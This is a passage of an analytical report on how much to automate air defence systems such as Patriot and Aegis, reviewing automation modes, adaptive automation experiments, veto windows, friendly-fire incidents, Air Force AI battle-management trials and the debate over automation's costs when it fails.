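The track's behaviour therefore signals when to raise the level of automation, so nobody has to notice that the crew is overloaded. If the crew remembers the rules, nobody has to announce the change during an attack either. As Druggan put it, "we can't blame the algorithm for a mishap"; the captain is accountable for every weapon that leaves the ship.

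He described four settings for the weapons.

| Setting | What the system does | What the crew does |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Leaves the engagement to the crew | Does everything |
| Semi-auto | Suggests an action | Decides and acts |
| Auto | Prepares the engagement up to the moment of firing, and in some cases fires | Usually fires |
| Auto special | Fires at tracks that meet the conditions | Can halt the engagement |

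The name of a setting doesn't reliably show whether the crew or the system fires. In Kahn and colleagues' "Auto SM", the system picks out threatening targets and the crew engages them by hand, while in Druggan's "auto", the system can sometimes fire by itself. A Patriot soldier would expect "automatic" to mean that the system always fires by itself.

Aegis also has rules for the earlier stages. Some assign tracks an identity, and others remove tracks from the display if they look like weather or other clutter. A crew can therefore automate much of the track sorting and still fire by hand. Patriot also permits this to some extent.

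The separate firing switch is useful because it lets a captain block every launch without changing the rules. In 2003 Patriot commanders had to improvise this by putting launchers on standby. But the switch still carries the danger of that arrangement, because if the weapons are in auto special when someone turns it to firing, the system could presumably engage at once any track that already meets the conditions.

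Rules set in advance still depend on the track being right, and they can't cover a situation that nobody foresaw.

### Army Patriot and Navy Aegis

In a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Kahn and colleagues use Patriot and Aegis to argue that an organisation can make its crews prone to automation bias. Both systems can be run almost by hand or left to fire unless someone stops them. Kahn and colleagues argue that the services that operate them used these similar options very differently.

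A 2002 Army manual made automatic engagement Patriot's default. Critics said Army training relied on rote drills. Crews, who also had Patriot's successes of 1991 in mind, learned to react quickly and trust the system. On Aegis ships, several qualified sailors help identify a track, and they can do so by hand even when the system is in an automatic mode. A 1991 Navy training manual warned sailors that the transponder equipment might be faulty. Kahn and colleagues conclude that the Army's practice was biased towards the system and the Navy's towards the human.

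The evidence supports the claim that the two services wrote different instructions for similar machines, but it is much weaker on whether those instructions changed how crews judged tracks. Nobody measured automation bias in either service, and there are no error rates to compare. The evidence on the Navy comes mainly from the 1991 manual, a 2003 master's thesis that simulated a cruiser's command centre, and one shootdown.

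The manual is not cautious enough to support the argument. It required crews to send aircraft to look at a contact that gave no transponder reply, but to assume the contact was an enemy if time was short. The crew that shot down the Tornado in 2003 reasoned in much the same way.

The *Vincennes*, one of the first ships with Aegis, shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the system correctly showed the airliner climbing, but the crew reported a military aircraft descending. They fairly use the case to warn that preferring human judgement has its own risks. But the only Navy engagement they examine in detail is a failure.

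Other differences could explain any gap in performance. A destroyer has a crew of about 300 and a command centre with many watch stations, while a Patriot shelter has three people. In 2003 Patriot crews also had to pick out a few real missiles while many friendly aircraft were flying. A fairer test would give both services' crews the same simulated tracks, time and staff, and change only the instructions.

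### A switch for the operator

The Army once considered giving Patriot crews more than two modes. Hawley (1994), in *Research Directions for Humans in Control of Automated Air Defense*, proposed treating the work of an engagement as a set of rules that the crew could divide between themselves and the computer. Before a battle, operators would choose a level anywhere between semi-automatic and automatic, for every track or only for some. They could also set the level separately for different jobs. For example, they might identify doubtful tracks almost by hand but let the computer engage any track they had labelled hostile.

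During the battle, the operators would watch measures of how well the defence was working. If it was going badly, they would change the division of work or adjust the conditions in the computer's rules. In quiet periods, planners would look for repeated failures and write new rules.

In this arrangement the operator chooses the level, based on those measures and his own sense of the load. He therefore knows which level is active, but the rest of the crew, the battalion and the next shift know only if he tells them or the display shows it.

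Switching also adds work, because someone has to set up the automation, start it and stop it. Hawley cites research by Kirlik in which the operator's strategy for managing such an aid was the biggest factor in whether people used it and whether it helped. Operators need help most when they have the least time to ask for it, and De Greef and Arciszewski, in *Triggering Adaptive Automation in Naval Command and Control*, think an overloaded operator would very likely neglect the switch.

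Hawley planned to test his ideas on a simulator, but the Army's contract ended for lack of funds before his company could finish building it. He was not sure that flexible levels would keep crews from losing situation awareness. Experiments in other fields are a little more encouraging. *Teaming With Technology* (Johnson, 2025) cites work in which people under high stress were more active and confident when they, rather than the machine, controlled changes in the level of automation.

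The Army is now replacing Patriot's control shelters with the Integrated Battle Command System, a network that lets one command post use several kinds of radars and launchers. The Army has published little about which levels of automation crews can choose, so it is unclear whether these include anything like Hawley's intermediate settings. The network should help a battery that would otherwise see only its own radar's tracks, but it could also make it harder to know which level is active. If several posts can use the same launcher, each has to know the launcher's current level and who last changed it.

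### A machine that changes the level

The machine could also decide when the crew needs help. De Greef and Arciszewski worked out such a scheme for the command centre of a Dutch warship. The computer and the operator each keep their own assessment of every track, so the computer always has an opinion ready. For each task and each track, the scheme then has four levels:

- *Advice*: the operator can look up the computer's assessment.
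- *Consent*: the computer also warns the operator when the two assessments differ.
- *Veto*: the computer acts on its own assessment and tells the operator, who can intervene.
- *System*: the computer does the task without telling anyone.

"Consent" here means less than management by consent usually does, since the computer only points out a disagreement.

Two kinds of event raise the level of automation. The first is a single track that the operator has missed, such as a hostile missile that nobody has engaged by a certain distance, or an aircraft still unidentified at a critical range. The computer then takes over that track as a safety net. The second is general overload, which the computer estimates from the number of tracks, how many are ambiguous, how often its assessments differ from the operator's, and how slowly the operator responds to warnings. It then takes over the work that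 matters least to the operator's situation awareness and should hand it back when the workload falls.

One worry is that the machine could gradually take over the decision to fire. Arciszewski, De Greef and Van Delft (2009) address this in *Adaptive Automation in a Naval Combat Management System* with "working agreements". Users set the lowest and highest permitted levels in advance, and the machine can move only between them. A captain could let the machine identify airliners during a busy hour but never let it launch a missile. When they wrote the paper, they knew of no adaptive automation in operational use.

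### What the experiments found

*Adaptive Automation for Human Supervision of Multiple Uninhabited Vehicles* (Parasuraman, Cosenzo and De Visser, 2009) reports the best-known military experiment. Sixteen young adults each ran 12 simulated five-minute reconnaissance missions. They identified targets seen by a drone, sent a ground robot around obstacles, answered radio calls and pressed a key whenever an icon moved on the map. The last task tested whether they were keeping up with the situation.

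Participants had no help in a third of the missions. In another third, software took over identifying targets halfway through. In the rest, it took over only if the participant had noticed fewer than half of the first four icon movements. A message on the screen and over a speaker announced the change. The first two rows below cover the second half of the missions.

| Measure | No aid | Aid always came on | Aid came on below the threshold |
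|---|---|---|---|
| Icon movements noticed | 22.6% | 42.9% | 57.8% |
| Questions about the situation answered correctly | 29.7% | 58.2% | 65.6% |
| Workload, rated from 0 to 100 | 42.5 | 32.5 | 23.8 |

Both versions of the aid helped a great deal. The threshold version did better than the fixed one on icon movements and workload, though the difference in the answers was not statistically significant. The relative gain over the fixed aid on icon movements is about 35%, although the paper gives 54% in one place.

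This gain is hard to attribute to the threshold, because nearly everyone fell below it. The aid came on in 60 of the 64 missions that had a threshold, at the same point as in the missions with the fixed aid. If participants had noticed 42.9% of the movements in those 60 missions, as they did with the fixed aid, they would have needed to notice 281% in the other four to reach the overall figure of 57.8%, which is impossible. Something other than the timing of the aid must have caused most of the difference, and the experiment doesn't show what. The experiment is therefore good evidence for giving busy people an aid, but only weak evidence for using a threshold to decide when they get it.

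Four events are also too few to judge a person's performance. Someone who notices half of all changes in the long run will notice at most one of four 31% of the time (5 cases in 16), and the software would then step in because of bad luck alone. Collecting those four events took two and a half minutes, while an incoming ballistic missile may leave the crew ten seconds.

*Adaptive Automation Based on an Object-Oriented Task Model* reports a Dutch trial with eight naval officers in a realistic command system. The trial found an overall efficiency effect of 60% and no negative side effects. The result is promising, but eight people are too few to reveal a rare error such as firing at an airliner, and efficient work on a display does not show that decisions to fire would be correct.

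A related analysis by de Greef and Arciszewski shows how hard it is to detect overload. Four Dutch warfare officers and four assistants worked through scenarios of about 20 minutes, some of which involved smugglers. In the smuggling scenarios, which had more ambiguous tracks, the sailors left more tracks waiting for an identity and took longer to respond to identification warnings. But the workload ratings they gave every 80 seconds were no higher. They seem to have kept the work comfortable by leaving some of it undone, and one admitted that he should have given the top rating much of the time. A machine that relied on these ratings to detect overload would not have helped them.

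De Greef and Arciszewski point out that physiological measurements lag behind the workload, and that a person may show signs of strain while still performing well through extra effort. They therefore favour combining several signals.

Johnson pooled 35 studies of adaptive automation published between 2000 and 2025. The average gain in task performance was about 0.35 standard deviations, which would put a typical participant with adaptive automation ahead of roughly 64% of those without it. The gain was about 0.30 for safety and failure handling, and 0.50 for workload. The comparison groups had either fixed automation or none, so some of the benefit may come from having any automation at all. Changes triggered by the person's state, such as high workload, worked best, followed by those triggered by events. Changes triggered by poor performance gave the smallest and least consistent gains,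 which is another reason to doubt a threshold like the one in the 2009 experiment.

### When the crew has the wrong level in mind

The chief objection to all these schemes is *mode confusion*, in which the crew does not know which level is active. An operator who wrongly thinks the system is in semi-automatic mode will feel safe taking another few seconds to check a track, and the system may fire during that time. If the operator makes the opposite mistake, neither the operator nor the system will fire at an incoming missile. The loss of the F/A-18 in 2003 was a case of mode confusion if Hawley's account of the director's order is right.

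A fixed level makes this mistake less likely because the crew has only one setting to remember. With rules set in advance, a crew can forget which rule covers a particular track, especially if an earlier shift wrote it. A change made by the machine is the most dangerous because nobody in the shelter chose it. Johnson warns that when automation adapts unexpectedly, the operator may fail to take over because he expects the machine to handle the problem.

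One remedy is to have few modes. If a crew can choose among four levels of automation for each of three types of track in each of three areas, it has nine settings to remember, with 262,144 possible combinations. With two levels, two types of track and no division by area, there are only four combinations. Fewer modes are also easier to test. But reducing them moves the system back towards the all-or-nothing choice that Hawley criticised in Patriot, so designers have to keep the distinctions that crews use and drop the rest.

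Another remedy is a clear display. Johnson recommends always showing the current level and preferably the reason for it. If a system treats tracks differently, the officer needs to know what will happen to the track in front of him, which a single light marked "automatic" cannot show. A short line beside the track could read "will fire in 12 seconds unless stopped" or "waiting for approval". Everyone involved in the decision should see the same line. Aegis command centres already have large shared displays for the captain and other officers, although Druggan thought the Navy could still improve its displays a good deal.

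The crew can also make any changes before an engagement rather than during it. If it takes five seconds to announce a new level and hear everyone acknowledge it, that is about 2% of the time available for the lone aircraft but half of the ten seconds available for a single missile. A simple rule would fix the level for a track once its engagement has begun, except that anyone in the crew could still order the system to hold fire. The soldiers at Al Udeid had warnings from the morning onwards, which gave them plenty of time to agree on their settings.

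Such a rule would prevent the machine from taking over the firing when the crew is busiest, which is when adaptive automation is supposed to be most useful. The machine could still take over other work, such as clearing clutter or identifying distant airliners. Similarly, the aid in the 2009 experiment identified targets but did not decide what to do about them.

Fixing the level early also makes the default more important. A crew surprised by an attack must fight at whatever level it last chose, which on a quiet night will probably be the default in the manual.

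## How well operators judge in the seconds available

Whatever level of automation a crew has set, the dispute over consent and vetoes depends on what an operator adds by checking a track before the system fires. If the operator catches none of the computer's mistakes, the check only adds delay.

*Patriot Missile Supervisory Control Study* (Bertuccelli, 2004) gives rough times for the steps of a Patriot engagement. Detection takes about 20 seconds. The officer then needs 10 to 60 seconds to verify the launch, the expected point of impact and the target's identity. Selecting a launcher and loading data into the missile takes another 20 seconds. By these figures, the officer's check takes between a fifth and three-fifths of the total time and varies more than any other step.

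### A veto window of 30 seconds

Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan (2005) tested at MIT how well one person can supervise several weapons at once (*Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies*). Each participant had 30 minutes to destroy 19 targets with four simulated unmanned aircraft. The orders changed during the mission, and sometimes a red message with a sound alert cancelled a target. Firing at a cancelled target represented the worst kind of error, such as hitting friendly forces.

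The 12 participants, nine of them Air Force officers or officer cadets, worked at one of four levels from Sheridan and Verplank's list, three people to a level:

- At level 1, a table listed the times at which each aircraft was due to act.
- At level 2, a coloured timeline showed the same schedule.
- At level 4, the computer also marked busy periods on the timeline and recommended ways to spread the work.
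- At level 6, the computer armed and fired the weapons. Up to 30 seconds beforehand, a box with a countdown let the operator veto the action.

Everyone did one session with seven changes of plan and one with 13. In the table below, *p* is the probability of differences at least this large if the level had no effect. Researchers usually look for a value below 0.05.

| Measure | Best level | Worst level | *p* |
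|---|---|---|---|
| Mission score | 6 | 4 | 0.076 |
| Time with any aircraft waiting for attention | 6 | 4 | 0.018 |
| Situation awareness, rated by an observer | 6 | 4 | 0.112 |
| Spare mental capacity | 2 | 1 | 0.002 |
| Cancelled targets destroyed | 2 and 4 | 1 and 6 | 0.878 |

Management by exception, at level 6, performed best on several measures, though only its advantage in waiting time was statistically significant across all four levels. In the busier session, it also scored significantly higher than level 4 (*p* = 0.032), but not than levels 1 and 2. People at level 6 had fewer buttons to press and more time to look at the map, so they understood the current situation better, but they were no better at predicting what would happen next.

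Mitchell and colleagues warn in their summary that level 6, which gave participants a veto, led them to wrongly destroy more cancelled targets, and they suspect that participants had become complacent about firing. However, participants destroyed only eight cancelled targets in the whole experiment, and those at level 1, who fired every weapon by hand, destroyed the most. With eight cases spread over four levels, a single lapse could have changed the ranking. The experiment therefore gives no sign that firing by hand is safer than a veto.

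Tempo had a clearer effect. Participants made one of the eight errors in the calmer session and seven in the busier one. Each person nominally had two chances to make this error in the calmer session and three in the busier one, so the error rate rose from about 4% to 19%.

The delays came mostly from inattention. In an average session, aircraft waited 264 seconds because the operator hadn't noticed they needed attention, 82 seconds while the operator was working on them, and 35 seconds while the operator finished with another aircraft. The first kind of delay was also the most closely tied to a poor score. If air defence is similar, faster decisions would save less time than a display that makes the operator look at the right track.

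At level 6, participants correctly cancelled an attack 13 times, but they used the veto box for only five of these. In the other eight, they removed the target from the aircraft's route, which took more steps. Mitchell and colleagues see this as a sign of real understanding. The layout may also have contributed, because the box showed the target, the action and the countdown, but not the message that the target was off limits, which appeared in a chat window elsewhere on the screen.

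Responding to a cancelled target is also easier than judging a doubtful track, because the message made clear what to do. The experiment tested whether people notice and act in time, but not whether they can tell an airliner from a missile.

### The same evidence in a different order

Leonard Adelman and Terry Bresnick studied that harder kind of judgement with Patriot officers in the Army's simulators at Fort Bliss, Texas. Officers saw the same information about a track in different sequences. *Examining the Effect of Information Sequence* (Adelman and Bresnick, 1995) reports that, under certain conditions, the order changed how officers identified the track and what they did about it.

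Order shouldn't matter. In the 1985 experiment with friendly and hostile aircraft, each cue multiplied the odds by a fixed factor, and a product is the same in any order. But people may adjust their belief one step at a time. In a simple version of a model by the psychologists Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn, a person has a belief *S*, between 0 and 1, that a track is hostile. A hostile sign of strength *a* and a friendly sign of strength *b* change it as follows:

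after a hostile sign: S + a(1 − S)

after a friendly sign: S − bS

Suppose the officer's belief starts at 0.5 and both signs have a strength of 0.5. If the hostile sign comes first, the belief rises to 0.75 and then falls to 0.375. If the friendly sign comes first, it falls to 0.25 and then rises to 0.625. An officer who fires above 0.5 would hold fire in the first case and shoot in the second, although the evidence is the same. Whatever the starting belief, the two results differ by *a* × *b*, the product of the signs' strengths, so the order matters most when two strong signs contradict each other.

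In this model the latest sign always counts for too much, an effect psychologists call *recency*. Real officers sometimes show the opposite, *primacy*, in which the first impression outweighs later signs. Adelman concludes in *Demonstrating the Effect of Context on the Information Processing* that the result depends on whether the officer can explain away the latest information. In an invented example, an officer already thinks a track is an enemy aircraft when it enters a corridor reserved for friendly flights. If he can tell himself that the enemy has learned where the corridor is, he keeps his first impression. If the track instead gives a valid encrypted reply, he can't explain it away, so he changes his mind.

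Adelman found these effects in two-person teams as well as in individuals. A second person in the shelter may therefore not catch the first one's mistake, since both have usually heard the same reports in the same order. Someone new to the track, or with a different source of information, would be a better check.

The findings also suggest a problem with consent, though the experiments did not test it. The computer's proposal to fire is often the last thing the officer sees before deciding, so recency bias would give it extra weight. Adelman and Bresnick planned to find out whether a different display could remove the bias. An obvious candidate is a display that shows all the evidence together, as in the table for the Tornado.

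### Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz. Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus bound for Dubai, took off 27 minutes late from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iranian military aircraft also used. About seven minutes later the *Vincennes* fired two missiles at the airliner, killing all 290 people on board.

US Navy investigators under Rear Admiral William Fogarty compared the ship's recorded data with the crew's accounts. The recordings showed an aircraft climbing steadily along a commercial air route and transmitting a civilian transponder code, but members of the crew had reported an Iranian F-14 fighter descending towards the ship. One operator had read a military code, probably because he had left his equipment querying the area around the airport, where it picked up another aircraft.

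The captain, Will Rogers, had about three minutes and 40 seconds between first hearing that the track might be a threat and deciding to fire. That is slightly more than the 210 seconds the crew has in the invented example of the lone aircraft. In that time, his crew called the aircraft by radio and got no reply, and one man looked for the flight in an airline timetable but didn't find it. Someone also said that the track might be a commercial aircraft, and Rogers raised his hand to acknowledge this.

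The crew therefore had time to check, and the ship had the right data. But neither the silence on the radio nor the failed search of the timetable showed that the aircraft was hostile. An airliner's pilots may not be listening to the frequency in use or may not realise a warning is meant for them, and a late flight won't match its timetable. A crew that expected an attack could easily take both as confirmation. The investigators thought at least one operator had unconsciously distorted the data to fit the attack he expected, which they called "scenario fulfillment".

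The display made the mistake easier to make because it showed altitude only as a number. An operator had to read the number, wait and read it again to tell whether the aircraft was climbing. An upward arrow might have helped Rogers more than another minute would have.

The captain of the nearby frigate *Sides* followed the same track and correctly judged that it was not a threat. He had the same few minutes but was not in the middle of a gunfight, which may be why he read the situation better.

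### The *Gettysburg* and the losses of 2026

The December 2024 shootdown in the Red Sea involved a newer version of the same problem. The cruiser *Gettysburg*, which was helping to protect the aircraft carrier *Harry S. Truman* against Houthi drones and missiles from Yemen, shot down an F/A-18 from the *Truman* that was fitted out to refuel other aircraft. According to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, the pilot assumed that the missile was meant for a Houthi weapon until it turned towards his aircraft. On the *Gettysburg*, the jet was identified as a Houthi anti-ship cruise missile, like others fired at the ships. Both aviators survived, and the cruiser narrowly missed a second F/A-18.

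*Five minutes of chaos* (Air Force Times, 2025) describes a friendly fire incident that, as the headline indicates, lasted about five minutes. That is long compared with a ballistic missile attack, but it covers the whole incident, and the crew had only part of it to decide whether to fire. The Navy uses the code word "Bittersweet" to warn of possible friendly fire, but by the time commanders saw what was happening, it was too late for the warning to help.

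The Navy's investigation, published in December 2025, describes failed equipment and a long pattern of rushed training. In a statement quoted by Janes, the Navy blamed too few chances for the cruiser to train with the rest of the carrier's group, a lack of cohesion across the group, and "lack of forceful backup on the cruiser". Forceful backup means that sailors speak up, and persist, when they think someone is about to make a mistake. The Navy did not blame automatic firing, so people presumably decided to fire.

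The missing backup is the most useful finding for this question. On the *Vincennes*, someone mentioned a commercial aircraft once, but the engagement went ahead. Under a consent rule, one officer can refuse the engagement, but that officer is often the person most committed to the mistaken picture. The check is stronger if anyone at a console can stop the shot and has practised doing so.

The losses of 2026 provide much less evidence about crews at air defence consoles. Abraham (2026), in *Iran war*, counts at least four American fighters lost to apparent friendly fire in the conflict with Iran. Three were F-15Es that went down over Kuwait early on 2 March, during an attack by Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones. All six crew members ejected safely. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) attributed the loss to "Kuwaiti air defenses",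 which suggests a missile battery, but people familiar with the matter told Air & Space Forces Magazine, in *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s*, that at least one Kuwaiti fighter was responsible.

The Kuwaiti F/A-18 may have launched three air-to-air missiles while responding to Iranian drones, according to AVweb's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es*, but American officials have not confirmed this. Iranian pilots later claimed on state television that their own raid on an American base in Kuwait had caused the confusion (Binnie, 2026, *Iranian F-5 pilots claim credit for Kuwaiti friendly fire shootdowns*).

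The fourth aircraft, an F-16, went down near the Strait of Hormuz on 4 December. Toropin reported that Central Command's preliminary finding was "incorrect targeting" by another American aircraft. If the reports about Kuwait are right, no battery or ship shot down any of the four aircraft. The losses show that people still misidentify aircraft in a crowded sky, but they are little help in deciding how much to automate in a control shelter.

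### Software and people on the same problems

The US Air Force has begun to compare AI with people directly. In a series of experiments called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming), development teams get about two weeks to build software for one part of air battle management.

In the second experiment, six companies and one Air Force team built tools to choose the best available weapon for an already identified target, according to the U.S. Air Force. The third took place in Las Vegas in September 2025 with American, Canadian and British operators, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*. The task was to draw up *courses of action*, or whole plans for dealing with a situation.

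| Experiment | Speed of the software | Accuracy of the software |
|---|---|---|
| DASH 2: matching weapons to targets | Recommendations in under ten seconds, and 30 times as many options as people alone | About the same as people, though in one case only 70% of recommendations were valid |
| DASH 3: courses of action | Up to 90% faster than traditional methods | Fewer errors than people for the best tool, with 97% of its plans viable |

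The figures for DASH 2 come from the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the programme, gave the percentages for DASH 3. The tool with 70% validity needed only one adjustment to exceed 90%.

The best software was therefore both faster and more accurate, which suggests that speed need not reduce accuracy. The tools took two weeks to build in 2025, so later ones should do better. However, the comparison put the people at somewhat of a disadvantage, because Air Force training does not usually cover the kind of scenario they faced in DASH 3, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026).

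The bottleneck also moves to the person who checks the output. In DASH 2, two companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. An officer who spent 20 seconds on each solution would need 100 minutes to review one problem's solutions. If 70% were valid, about 90 of the 300 would be wrong.

Major General Robert Claude of the US Space Force described those errors as subtle. Militarnyi's *Artificial Intelligence Creates Battle Plans Faster Than Humans Can* gives the example of a plan that used the wrong sensor for the weather. A reviewer has to know the weather to catch that, so a quick glance at the plan isn't enough. Claude expected that people would have to check the plans for the foreseeable future. TWZ's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* contrasts his caution with the enthusiasm of the Air Force's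 press release.

For an air defence crew, these experiments support letting software match interceptors to targets, with a person approving the plan instead of composing it. They do not show how to avoid the dangerous error of misidentifying a target, because in DASH 2 the target's identity was settled before the software began. A tool that chooses the best weapon for each track can still help to shoot down an airliner that has been misidentified.

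### When a check is worth its seconds

The value of a check depends on how its benefits and costs change with time. Let *q(t)* be the share of mislabelled friendly aircraft that an officer catches in *t* seconds, and *r(t)* the share of real missiles that get through because of the delay. As before, *p* is the probability that a track labelled as a missile is really a friendly aircraft, *F* is the number of people on board, and *M* is the number a missile would kill. If every interceptor hits, the check saves lives on average when

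p × F × q(t) > (1 − p) × M × r(t)

Suppose *p* is 1%, a missile would kill five people, and a 20-second check catches half the errors. If the aircraft at risk is a fighter carrying two people, the check is worthwhile only if the delay lets through fewer than about one missile in 500. If it is an airliner carrying 200 people, the limit is about one in five.

Checking the track often does no harm, because *r(t)* stays at zero until the last useful moment to fire. Instead of firing as soon as it can, a system could count down to that moment while the crew looks at the track. The main argument against waiting is that the battery may need the time for a second shot if the first one misses.

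The benefit doesn't start at once either, because an officer has to notice the warning, find the track, read something relevant to it and press a button. If these steps take two, three, five and two seconds, a useful veto takes 12 seconds, and a ten-second window has no benefit because *q* is still zero when it closes. Five seconds for the reading is optimistic, since the practised aircrew in the experiment by Hurault and colleagues needed about six to check a simple statement against a picture.

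A check is usually worth having when an aircraft leaves the crew several minutes, but with a ballistic missile that leaves ten seconds, it is worth having only if the officer has already been following the air picture and the reason for doubt is on the screen when the countdown starts.

Besides a countdown and a button, a usable veto window therefore has to draw the operator's attention to the right track and show what will happen if nobody acts. Beside the button, it should show the strongest evidence against firing, preferably from a source other than the one that produced the label. It should mark changes such as a climb, so that operators don't have to compare numbers from memory. Like the invented display for the Tornado, it should also mark any check that nobody has made. The button should stop that one shot without disabling the defence against everything else, or crews will hesitate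 to use it.

If commanders put false tracks into exercises to test their crews, they could also vary the length of the window. Counting how many of these tracks officers stop in windows of 10, 20 and 40 seconds would estimate *q(t)* directly.

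## Whether more automation makes failures worse for trained crews

An officer can stop a bad shot only by noticing that the computer is wrong. Many human-factors researchers think people get worse at this as the machine does more of the work. Wickens and others call this the *lumberjack effect*, because the taller a tree is, the harder it falls. On this view, more automation improves results and reduces workload while the machine works, but makes results worse when it fails. The usual explanation is the out-of-the-loop problem, which grows with automation because people who do less of a task lose situation awareness.

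If this is true of air defence crews, commanders can't choose a mode by watching routine exercises, because the mode that looks best there could be the most dangerous when the computer mistakes an aircraft for a missile.

### Eighteen experiments

The main evidence is the 2014 meta-analysis by Linda Onnasch, Wickens, Huiyang Li and Dietrich Manzey. They combined 18 experiments, each comparing at least two degrees of automation on the same task.

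Few of the original papers reported the size of their effects, so Onnasch and colleagues worked with ranks. In each experiment, they gave manual work rank 0, the least automated condition rank 1, and so on. They then ranked the same conditions by how well people performed, treating two conditions as tied unless the difference between them was statistically significant. They measured how well the two rankings agreed in each experiment and averaged the results.

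Their measure of agreement, Kendall's tau, compares the conditions two at a time. Without ties, it is

tau = (pairs that agree − pairs that disagree) / all pairs

Tau runs from +1, when more automation always goes with a better result, to −1, when it always goes with a worse one. Suppose an experiment has manual, partly automated and highly automated groups, and the automation then stops, so everyone has to work by hand. The manual group does best, the highly automated group second and the partly automated group worst. More automation went with a worse result in two of the three pairs of groups and a better result in one, so tau is (1 − 2)/3, or −0.33.

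| Measure | Experiments | Average correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | +0.509 |
| Return-to-manual performance | 9 | −0.337 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.294 |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.242 |

*Return-to-manual performance* is how well people do a task by hand after its automation has stopped. On average, the nine experiments that measured it resembled the invented one, in that more automation usually went with worse performance, but with many exceptions. Five pointed to harm, three showed essentially no relation and one pointed to a benefit.

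The correlations reflect the order of the differences between groups, not their size. A group that took one second longer to recover gets the same rank as a group that missed the problem, as long as both differences are statistically significant. A commander therefore can't use the figure of −0.337 to estimate how many more bad shots to expect.

The evidence that more automation improves routine performance is also much stronger than the evidence that it does harm. Onnasch and colleagues used one-sided tests, which can detect an effect only in the predicted direction, and got *p* = 0.031 for return-to-manual performance and 0.049 for situation awareness. The more common two-sided test would double these to about 0.06 and 0.10, both above the usual limit of 0.05. The *p*-value for routine performance would be well below that limit with either test.

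### Where the harm seems to begin

Onnasch and colleagues looked separately at six experiments in which the more automated condition went beyond analysing information and helped to choose an action. In these, automation's correlation with routine performance rose to 0.68, and its correlation with return-to-manual performance fell to −0.90, close to a perfect inverse relation. They concluded that harm is most likely when automation moves from analysing information to helping choose an action. One possible reason is that people remember a situation better if they have had to work out what to do about it themselves.

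They advise designers to keep people involved in choosing and carrying out actions if those people may have to take over. They also doubt that a medium degree of automation is best, because they found no degree below which automation brought benefits without drawbacks.

The figure of −0.90 rests on very little evidence. Only two of the six experiments measured return-to-manual performance, according to the results the meta-analysis lists for each. The same three researchers ran both, and two of them also worked on the meta-analysis. The boundary is still plausible, because wrong recommendations did more harm than wrong information in the experiments on decision aids, but the meta-analysis supports it less than a reader would think from the figure alone.

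### Students and professionals

Fourteen of the 18 experiments used students as participants. Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning, who study automation in nuclear control rooms, identified the other four. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, they point out that one of these used military personnel on a task outside their expertise. Only one of the four, a study of air traffic controllers, measured return-to-manual performance, and it found no relation between that performance and the degree of automation.

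Jamieson and Skraaning accept that the trade-off may predict how students do on a task they learned a few hours earlier. They object to applying it to complex workplaces, and complain that the meta-analysis contained no warning against doing so.

Professionals could handle automation failures better or worse than students. Trained operators know what normal operation looks like and have procedures for failures. But they may also have seen the automation work correctly hundreds of times, which no student in a two-hour session has.

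### Reactor crews in a simulator

In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2019), Jamieson and Skraaning tested the trade-off with eight licensed crews of three in a simulator of a complete nuclear control room. A computer system guided the crews through their operating procedures, and each crew used a manual version of it and three increasingly automated ones.

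Each scenario had three phases:

1. For about half an hour, the crew tested the plant's pressure relief system by opening and closing 16 pilot valves. One of these failed and left a relief valve stuck open. The crew could fix this by closing a second valve, called a block valve.
2. A fault elsewhere, such as a leak, brought the relief system into use. The crew had to close the block valve quickly or the plant would lose coolant.
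3. The reactor shut down automatically, which opened the relief valves again and brought the problem back.

The degree of automation had no significant effect on workload or on how well crews dealt with the failure. Situation awareness rose with automation, the opposite of what the lumberjack effect predicts. Automation accounted for about 30% of the variation in awareness scores.

### The objections to the study

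Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* that the automation in this experiment never failed. A valve failed, but the procedure system kept working. An aid that helps people manage faults and doesn't itself go wrong could easily be more helpful at a higher level of automation. They argued that a test of the trade-off would require the aid to stop working or suggest a wrong step.

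The procedure system depended on the valves, so when one stuck, the system could not go on to its next step and the operators had to solve the problem themselves. Even some critics of the study accepted the stuck valve as a fair example of automation failure. But the system gave the crews no false information, so the experiment can't show what happens when automation misleads people, as it did when a Patriot crew shot down the Tornado in 2003.

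Another objection concerns the awareness measure. After each scenario, operators rated how important eight readings, such as a pressure or a valve position, had been, and the researchers compared their ratings with those of experts. Wickens and colleagues point out that an operator may know that a valve matters without knowing whether it is open. Similarly, a Patriot officer may know that a transponder reply is important without knowing that his equipment never sent the unencrypted query. The measure may also overstate how aware the crews were during the scenario, because they gave their ratings afterwards, when they'd had time to work out what had gone wrong.

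The operators thought that more automation left them further out of the loop and made the system harder to work with. Wickens and colleagues say that these ratings deserved more weight. Jamieson and Skraaning answer that the crews may have been unused to the new automation or disliked it. Either interpretation could be right, and opinions don't measure performance. But it would be odd to trust the operators' ratings of which readings mattered and then disregard what they said about their own grasp of the work.

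The study also didn't measure routine performance, so it tested only one side of the trade-off. With only eight crews, it could easily have missed a real effect. By a rough calculation, an experiment that compares two conditions with eight crews would need a difference of about 1.2 standard deviations to have an 80% chance of detecting it, which is very large for this kind of research.

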